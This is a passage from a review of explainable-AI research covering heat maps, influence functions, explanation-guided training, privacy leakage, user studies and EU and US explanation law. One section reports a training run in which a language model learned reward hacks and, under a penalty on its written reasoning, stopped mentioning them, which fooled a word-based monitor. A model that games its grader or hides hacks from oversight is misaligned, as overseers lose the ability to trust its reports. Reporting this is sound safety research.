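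In most of these tests, the experimenters knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help users who don't. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class of pictures. The networks had to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees or recognise breeds of dog. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes switched the answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

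They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the shortcut network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but the maps of the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better in the sound network (0.76) than in the shortcut network (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the sound network relied on it. No method reliably revealed the blur.

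Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no usable warning for pictures without the tag. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two networks. But a developer normally has only one network and can't make that comparison, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, and some saw results from TCAV, which uses concept vectors to test whether a named concept affects a class. A control group saw only the network's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

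| Explanation | Not warned: sound network | Not warned: shortcut network | Warned: sound network | Warned: shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the shortcut network only if they had been warned about possible shortcuts and were given TCAV explanations. SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made unwarned participants a little more doubtful, since those participants rated the shortcut network a point lower than the sound one. But their rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop many networks from being released.

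*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation in the same situation and concludes, more hopefully, that some may detect unknown shortcuts. Lapuschkin's padding is a real example. The researchers hadn't suspected it, but it was present in the pictures they examined, and they noticed it through clustering. Adebayo's results are most worrying for cues that are invisible or absent from the pictures someone inspects.

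### Do heat maps just follow what stands out?

The false alarms in Adebayo's study could mean that explanations highlight a tag because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*, using a setup similar to the cat-and-dog example from the first section. They made three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

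The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, was 92% on new pictures of the same kind, but 79% on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. If heat maps reflect what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more weight in these networks than in those trained on the second version.

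It hardly did. With a watermark in the picture, its area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whichever version the network came from. Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in this importance each factor explained. These are the figures for the first two versions:

| Method | Whether the test picture has a watermark | Whether the watermark predicted the animal in training |
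|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε rule | 70% | 3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ rule | 67% | 3% |

Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark even more importance. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network at all, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the brightness values so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more.

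Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the horse tag. The horse tag finding holds up, because cutting and pasting the tag changed the classifier's answers. But the study casts doubt on inferring that a network relies on a watermark just because an explanation highlights it.

This result may not hold more widely, because the study used one type of network and default settings, and ignored whether a pixel counted for or against "dog". Two of the methods described above gave different results. Hinns and Martens explained all their networks on the same watermarked pictures, and the watermark's rank still rose with its share in training. They averaged positive and negative scores within each segment before dropping the sign, so opposing scores cancelled out. OSCAR's correlations also fell as its training data became more balanced, and they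 came from Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. Keeping the sign or using a coarser map may therefore help, but nobody has compared these choices in one experiment.

### Finding memorised and mislabelled examples

Influence functions trace an answer back to training examples instead of pixels. They estimate how the loss on some picture would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017. In its usual form, the estimate is

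change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here n is the number of training examples, and each g is a list of the slopes of the loss on one example with respect to each weight. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. At the end of training, the slopes from all the examples cancel out. Removing one example leaves an imbalance of g_train/n, and dividing that by the curvature gives how far the weights move before the slopes cancel again.

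Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts that weight for every input. Its training data are 2, 2, 2 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. Training sets the weight to the average, 4. The slope of the loss for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1. With four examples, the formula predicts that removing the 10 would move the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would give 2. The estimate improves as the dataset grows, because each example matters less.

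To look for memorised examples, we use the same example as both g_test and g_train. The score then estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it hadn't trained on it. The score is 36/4 = 9 for the 10 and 4/4 = 1 for each 2, so a person checking the data would start with the 10. Koh and Liang tried this on a simple spam filter after mislabelling a tenth of the training emails. Checking the emails with the highest scores first uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking at random or starting with the highest loss.

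Influence scores are harder to compute for deep networks. For the Inception network in Zhang's random-label experiment, which has 1.65 million weights, H would have about 2.7 trillion entries, so practical versions approximate it. When weights outnumber examples, the loss is also flat in some directions and H has no inverse, which people usually fix by adding a small constant. With that fix, the score for a memorised example can be almost zero, because a network that has fitted a wrong label perfectly has almost zero slope for that example. A 2020 paper by Basu and others is titled *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*.

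Memorisation can be measured directly by training many networks, each on a random part of the data, and comparing those that saw a picture with those that didn't. If the first group labels it correctly 95% of the time and the second 10%, the first group has memorised it. This takes a lot of computation. A quicker alternative is to list the training pictures that a network still gets wrong early in training. For Kubo's largest network, such a list would have consisted largely of wrongly labelled pictures after 100 passes through the data. Neither method can distinguish a wrongly labelled picture from a rare but correctly labelled one, such as the only hairless cat, so a person has to look at the pictures.

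Influence functions are less useful for detecting shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues found that tagged training pictures ranked higher when the picture being explained was also tagged, but the user had to know which picture to choose. The most influential pictures also tended to come from the right class, which could reassure a user about a network that was relying on the tag.

### When a simpler check is better

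If labelled data from another source exist, testing on them is the best first step, because it requires neither an explanation method nor a prior suspicion of a particular shortcut. Developers often skip this test. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that they usually test medical networks on patients from the same population as the training data. A proper test can require a lot of data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut that both sources share, and it doesn't identify the cause of a poor result.

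Heat maps are most useful for suggesting a cause, or when there are no outside data. They work best if the cue is visible, confined to one place, and common enough to appear in the pictures someone inspects. Clustering the maps makes rarer cues easier to find.

Once a cue is suspected, deleting, swapping or adding it gives better evidence of whether the network relies on it than any heat map. The edited picture should still look natural, and random edits of the same size should serve as a control, as they did for the X-rays. A cue that is spread over the whole picture, such as a patient's sex, is difficult to edit, so it is easier to sort the test pictures by that attribute and compare error rates.

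When data have named fields, researchers can check them before training a network. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied networks that identify types of encrypted internet traffic. They measured how much information each field in a data packet gave about the right answer, corrected for chance, and had experts judge the highest-scoring fields. Internet addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three kinds of task, though they often reflect only where and how the traffic was recorded. Replacing them with random values lowered a network's accuracy on all six datasets, in one case from 88% to 78%.

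The drop confirms that the neural network used the addresses, but not that using them was a mistake, since they might be reliable in a factory whose computer network never changes. The method also examines one field at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of fields. It has no obvious counterpart for photographs, because no single pixel has a fixed meaning.

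## Does training on explanations reduce overfitting?

Once a developer knows that her network relies on a coloured patch, she can try to train it not to. In explanation-guided learning, a person marks the part of each training picture that should matter. The classic form of this method penalises the network for attribution scores outside the marked region.

### A second term in the loss

The best-known early version comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. In simplified form, the training loss becomes

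loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (1 − mᵢ) |aᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the attribution score of pixel i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, so only scores outside the region add to the loss. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues used gradients as the scores. Grad-CAM would also work, because the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter its map.

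In a linear model, this penalty works as intended. The slope is the same everywhere, so a smaller slope means the model relies less on that input. The penalty works like weight decay applied only to the unwanted inputs. In the additive model from an earlier section, a strong penalty on the colour of the corner would have almost the same effect as setting its weight to zero by hand.

A neural network can escape the penalty, because its slope may be zero at every training picture even though its answer depends entirely on the patch. Let c stand for the colour of the patch, from −1 for pure blue to 1 for pure red, and suppose the network computes

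max(0, c + ½) − max(0, c − ½)

The result is 0 for blue and 1 for red, but the slope is 0 at both colours. This is the same saturation that makes gradients miss an important input.

A made-up comparison shows why training might even favour such a network. The attribution scores are shares that add up to 100%, and λ is 0.5. The prediction losses are for networks that are right 95% or 94% of the time and whose confidence always equals their accuracy.

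| Network | Prediction loss | Attribution outside the animal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the patch, with a steep slope | 0.20 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Reads the patch, but is flat at red and blue | 0.20 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Recognises the animal | 0.23 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.28 |

As intended, the penalty gives the animal network a lower total than the ordinary patch network, but the flat patch network has the lowest total. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training finds solutions like this.

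### An experiment with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel ran such an experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in November 2026. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the size, angle and position of the clothes. The network had to identify which of ten classes the clothing belonged to. Because the researchers had made the pictures, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing and could use those as the marked region.

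They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background associated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. A fourth version had no shortcut. Each version had 20,000 training pictures and two test sets of 5,000. In one test set, the shortcut was as reliable as in training, and in the other it was random.

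The researchers tried four additions to the loss, two of which act on the explanation:

- **Invariance** penalises the share of attribution that falls outside the object.
- **Alignment** penalises any difference between the attribution map and the outline of the object.

The other two use the same marked region to alter the training pictures:

- **Sufficiency** also trains the network on a copy in which an average colour replaces everything except the object.
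- **Uncertainty** covers the object and trains the network to give all ten classes equal probability.

They tested these additions on a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For each addition, they tried five values of λ, with five random starts per value.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the test with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two additions that act on the explanation raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 points. Uncertainty rarely helped. The gains were largest where the shortcut had been most reliable in training. Accuracy did not improve notably on the version without a shortcut, so the experiment provides no evidence that explanation-guided learning reduces overfitting in the narrow sense.

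All these accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers report results for the value of λ that did best on the test with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut can't run that test. She would have to choose λ by ordinary validation accuracy, which often stayed the same or fell when the network relied less on the shortcut.

To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on the object alone and the shortcut alone. They scored each network by subtracting its accuracy on shortcuts from its accuracy on objects, so a network that is right about 40% of the objects and 90% of the shortcuts scores −50 points. ResNet18 without guidance relied more on the coloured square than on the object, even when the square had matched only half the training pictures. Sufficiency shifted the score most reliably. Invariance and Alignment shifted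 it less, and only sometimes.

The heat maps suggest that the penalty changed the networks' gradients more than their behaviour. The researchers penalised plain gradients, and maps based on gradients and two related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, improved most. Maps from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the picture improved less. If the networks had stopped using the shortcut, those maps should have improved clearly too.

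When the square matched 95% of the labels, ResNet18 trained with all four additions did better on the test with random squares, relied more on the object, and had much more plausible heat maps. But the maps became less faithful, as measured by a test that alters the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels. The researchers interpret this to mean that training increased the heat maps' focus on the object more than it increased the network's reliance on it.

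Penalties on explanations can work. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research on cracks in materials where a penalty was useful, with a target explanation based on the physical stress around the tip of the crack. Their own experiment used artificial pictures and only one kind of attribution during training, but its result is consistent with a 2021 study by Viviano and others, which found that better-placed heat maps did not necessarily improve results on shifted data.

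### Why altering the pictures works better

Sufficiency and Invariance use the same marked region, but only Sufficiency removes the shortcut. A network that relies on the patch has no information to use in a picture of a cut-out cat, so flat slopes no longer help it. If it assigns 50% each to cat and dog, its loss on the cut-outs is ln 2, or 0.69. With λ = 0.5, that adds 0.35 to the loss of each patch network in the earlier table, bringing each total to 0.55. The animal network does as well on the cut-outs as on the originals, so its total is about 0.34.

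But sufficiency also has a loophole. A network could use the patch when there is one and the animal when there isn't. Its total would be 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31, lower than the animal network's. That would be fine for users' photographs, which have no patches, but the network would still be wrong whenever a patch had the misleading colour. The experiment's test with random squares contained many such pictures, which may be one reason the gains were modest.

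Marking a region works only if the shortcut and the real evidence are in different places. A colour cast covers the object too, so neither approach stops a network from using it. The cut-out object keeps its tint. Penalising attributions outside the marked region also fails, because the network can take the tint from the object's own pixels, which are inside that region.

Sufficiency therefore helped less, and less consistently, on colour casts. The penalties on explanations came closer to matching it there, though their gains were also small. A developer who suspected the tint was a problem could vary it at random during training, but then she wouldn't need to mark any objects.

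### Corrections that need no explanation

Other corrections use group labels, which record both the right answer and whether the cue is present. The cat and dog pictures form four groups: cats with red patches, cats with blue ones, and the same for dogs. Two popular methods use nothing else:

- **Group DRO** keeps track of the loss in each group and gives more weight to groups where it is high.
- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the animal and that the last layer just gives the patch too much weight.

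In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared these in April 2026 with three methods based on explanations:

- **P-ClArC** finds the concept vector for the cue and removes that component from the network's activations.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of vector but penalises the network if its output changes along it. This is the 2017 idea applied to an internal feature instead of pixels.
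- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. If a teacher sees that an altered picture still shows a cat, the picture joins the training data with the label "cat".

The researchers made the task hard on purpose. Eight of the nine settings had only 800 training pictures, and the cue was so reliable that the smallest groups had eight pictures each. The ninth used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size was a misleading sign of maturity. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, averaged over the four groups, when the methods received correct group labels, which CFKD doesn't need.

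| Method | Mean of the nine settings | Follicles |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 83.9% |

The explanation-based methods performed better overall, but the comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on pictures that the network hasn't seen. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender reused training pictures, usually 32. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the last layer had almost nothing left to learn. With the follicles, DFR had 372 pictures and nearly matched CFKD. The remaining 1.2-point difference was measured on about 150 test images, too few to separate the two methods.

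This problem links the two senses of overfitting. In seven of the nine settings, the uncorrected network classified every training picture correctly, including the few where the cue was misleading. On new pictures, its accuracy in the worst group was between 1% and 42%. It had apparently relied on the shortcut for most of the training pictures and memorised the exceptions. Giving more weight to those exceptions has little effect if the network already fits them, so Group DRO needs strong weight decay to limit memorisation.

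CFKD also had help that the other methods lacked, because a second network, trained on balanced data, acted as its teacher. In most settings, a human teacher would have had to judge four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures. Bender also co-invented CFKD. These facts don't make the result wrong, and a 13-point gap over Group DRO is hard to attribute to luck alone, but the result is a best case for the method.

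RR-ClArC can in principle correct for a colour cast, because it works on a direction inside the network, which isn't tied to a place in the picture. On tissue slides from two hospitals with different staining colours, it raised accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%. When the researchers distributed the same colours differently among the classes, it did not improve accuracy (75.4% before and 75.1% after).

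It also depends on correct group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering heat maps with SpRAy and got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. Even with correct labels, the smallest groups usually had two validation pictures each, so measured accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor guide for choosing settings.

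Neither study compared penalizing pixel attributions with rebalancing the groups, so it is unclear which a developer should prefer. But in both studies, the method that did best overall changed the training pictures. CFKD uses explanations to decide which pictures to add, and it doesn't reward the network for better-looking explanations.

### When the explanation becomes the target

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A heat map that highlights the animal is some evidence that the network uses the animal, but only if nobody trained the network to produce such maps. After that training, the developer needs a separate check, such as recolouring the patch.

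A similar thing can happen with the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Developers often train these models with an automatic grader, and a model can learn reward hacks, which satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. Like shortcuts, these work in training but not for the intended purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

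Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that their number also rose by 26%. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown an improvement even though the total number of hacks rose.

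In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional hacking, which ordinary training can also encourage. The run was small and not part of any production model. Written reasoning is also easier to change than a heat map, since the model only has to choose different words. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

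## What do explanations cost, and do they help their users?

A lender runs its model once to decide on a loan application, but may have to run it thousands of times to explain the decision. Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. Whether explanations are worth the extra computation and privacy risk depends largely on how people use them.

### Computing cost

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible group of features. Each feature is either present or absent, so d features form 2ᵈ groups:

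| Features | Groups | Time at 1,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

If the lender fills in missing values from 100 example applicants instead of one baseline, each group needs 100 evaluations, and the calculation takes more than three years instead of 12 days. Linear models and decision trees have faster exact methods. For neural networks, people usually estimate the scores from a sample, for instance by adding the features one at a time in 100 random orders. With 30 features, that takes about 3,000 evaluations, or three seconds.

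The estimates then contain random error, and halving it takes four times as many orders. Suppose any one of the 30 features is enough to produce the answer. A feature then makes a difference only when it comes first, so each has a true score of 1/30. In 100 random orders, each feature comes first about three times on average. But on average one of the 30 never comes first and scores zero, while another will probably come first at least seven times and get more than double its true score. A reader would see equally important features ranked as if they differed in importance.

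A plain gradient takes one backward pass however many features there are, and Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300. These methods are fast enough to run on every picture in a dataset. Averaging scores over 25 retrained models keeps the ranking from depending on one training run, but it requires training those models and running the explanation method on each one.

Methods that describe a network's internals require a lot of work up front. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder with a dictionary eight times that size has 32,768 entries and about 268 million weights. One autoencoder for each layer adds up to 8.6 billion weights, slightly more than the model itself has. Training them takes far less computation than training the model did, because it uses much less text. But the 32 dictionaries contain about a million entries, and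 someone still has to work out what each one means.

The same model has about 459,000 neurons. Explaining them requires no extra training and less than half as many descriptions. But testing 20 candidate descriptions per neuron, as in the project that Arora and colleagues drew on, would still mean testing about 9 million. Agents that run their own experiments cost more per neuron. If an agent used 200,000 tokens per neuron and a million tokens cost $1, explaining every neuron in the model would cost about $92,000. The developer has to repeat some of this work whenever they retrain the model. A developer who wants to check one suspicion, such as the coloured patch, can train a probe on a few thousand pictures for almost nothing.

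### What explanations reveal about the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Explanations can help with such attempts because networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. *DeepLeak* (2026) explains that when a model is confident, small changes to the input hardly affect its answer, so the attribution scores are small and vary little. The slope of a predicted probability p includes the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 at 90% confidence to 0.001 at 99.9%, so the gradients may be about 90 times smaller for a memorised record. Small scores are imperfect evidence that a record was in the training data, because a network can also be very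 confident about an easy record it has never seen.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found, on a variety of datasets, that explanations calculated by working backwards through a network, such as gradients, can leak a significant amount of information about individual training examples. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also reveal whether an example was in the training data, though generally less than raw gradients in the settings tested. The amount leaked depends on the number of inputs, the number of classes and the degree of overfitting, so no single figure describes a method's risk.

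*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies overfitting as a main cause of membership leakage. Overfitting in the narrow sense can therefore harm the people in the training data even when the model's test error is acceptable. More training data or stronger weight decay should reduce both overfitting and leakage.

Choosing a different explanation method is less satisfactory. The same review reports that methods which alter the input and observe the output are comparatively resistant to leakage because they query the model on unnatural inputs, but those inputs can also make the explanations less faithful. Among methods that score input features, those that give better explanations can leak more. A model's predictions and confidence scores also leak some information, so a developer needs to know how much more an explanation leaks.

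### Do people catch more mistakes?

Ideally, an explanation would lead people to follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But an explanation that only made people follow the model more often would also improve their results if the model was usually right, so an experiment has to separate these two effects.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI's advice. The AI combined several kinds of input and was right in 75% of the trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each kind of input, an explanation in ordinary language, or both. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice 61.8% of the time with the overall advice alone, 63.9% with explanations added, and 66.9% with both additions.

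| | Overall advice only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |

People followed the AI more often, but they were hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The increase in following wrong advice could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that the additions made people worse at catching mistakes, but it also gives no evidence that the additions helped.

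If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the additions would stop helping once its accuracy fell below about 47%. Someone who always followed this AI would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups. When participants overrode the AI, its advice was right about two thirds of the time.

Expertise only partly protects users from over-relying on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited through the website Prolific on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, both groups made more wrong decisions with its suggestions than without them, whether it gave only its answer, added written reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. With the answer alone, the rate of over-reliance was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for the others. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

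These results make sense if an explanation is no easier to check than the answer. A person who doesn't know whether a diagnosis is right may not know whether the highlighted shadow supports it either. If the explanations of right and wrong answers look equally reasonable, they can only change how much she trusts the answers in general.

### Experiments with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed about 50 studies and judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and its follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report two further experiments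 with an AI that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The accuracy figures for melanoma are the average of the share of cancers recognised and the share of harmless cases recognised.

| Experiment | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% (no significant gain) |
| Melanoma, 109 clinicians (116 for the effect of explanations) | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant gain |
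| Melanoma follow-up, 76 dermatologists | Not compared | 79.9% | 82.7% (significant gain) |

The AI's answer helped much more than its explanation did in both experiments that measured the two separately. The neurosurgeons' 0.8-point gain from heat maps is about 7 more correct readings out of 875, and it may partly reflect practice, since they always saw the heat maps last.

The follow-up compared explanations with AI support alone and found a gain of 2.8 points, which is evidence that explanations help, but 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. In the first melanoma experiment, explanations had raised clinicians' trust and confidence without significantly improving their diagnoses. A hospital that evaluated the tool by asking doctors whether they trusted it could therefore have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved diagnosis.

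People without medical training may benefit more from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay readers interpreted radiology reports with help from an AI. Their decisions matched the expert answers more often when they received explanations, even after the analysis accounted for whether the AI's prediction was correct. An explanation can teach a lay reader medical terms that a radiologist already knows.

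*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations gave no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence as a percentage. In another study, with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system worked. The paper also reports that results across the field are often inconsistent, which earlier reviewers attributed mainly to differences in how researchers measure success.

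Most explanation methods are never tested with people. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites a paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability With Humans*.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

The best-known success aimed instead to teach people what a model had learned. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond human knowledge, and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied such positions and became better at solving them.

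Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the task suits explanations better than most. The grandmasters had the skill to check a move and could study the position until they saw why it was good, rather than having to decide within a minute whether to trust one answer. They also clearly had things to learn from AlphaZero, unlike users of a model that is right about as often as they are.

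### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025 on what people in her position can demand under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. "The mere communication of an algorithm" is not enough. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

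The word "actually" makes an explanation's faithfulness to the model a legal matter. A simple model that imitates the real one, or a fluent paragraph that sounds right, may not describe what the company did. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Counterfactual explanations do this, and the company can check each one by running the model again, but it may choose one based on something the customer cannot change.

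Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a right to explanation for decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions.

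An amendment in July 2026 delayed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delayed rules include the duty to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the change.

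It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The list of delays in *Article 113* doesn't include it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying these uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Other transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026, regardless of a system's risk class. They apply to products that talk to users, generate media or assess people's emotions, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Some generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to label their output. These duties are mainly to tell people that AI is involved, which doesn't require a method for explaining a network.

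Such methods can supply only part of what Article 86 requires. A description of the AI system's role has to cover whether an employee could overrule it and how often that happens, and heat maps don't show either. Attribution scores and counterfactuals come closer to providing the main elements of the decision, but an organisation would still have to check that these explanations accurately describe its model.

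### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have long had to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

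For scoring systems, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. These invented scores show how much that can matter:

| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
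|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 27 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant lost 2 points on income, 8 on credit history and 10 on debts, so debts are the first reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 15 on income, 10 on credit history and 12 on debts, so income is the first reason. Both notices would be lawful. The two comparisons use different baselines, a choice discussed in the section on attribution methods. For an additive model like this one, the shortfalls are SHAP scores with the sign reversed. The first comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to pass next time.

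A neural network has no separate score for each factor, so the lender has to estimate one. Methods other than the two described are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. But the version of SHAP that fills in missing values from matching examples can give credit to a feature the model never uses, so a notice based on it could name a factor the lender never scored. An additive model avoids this problem, usually with some loss of accuracy. The lender can also test a proposed reason by changing that factor and running the model again.

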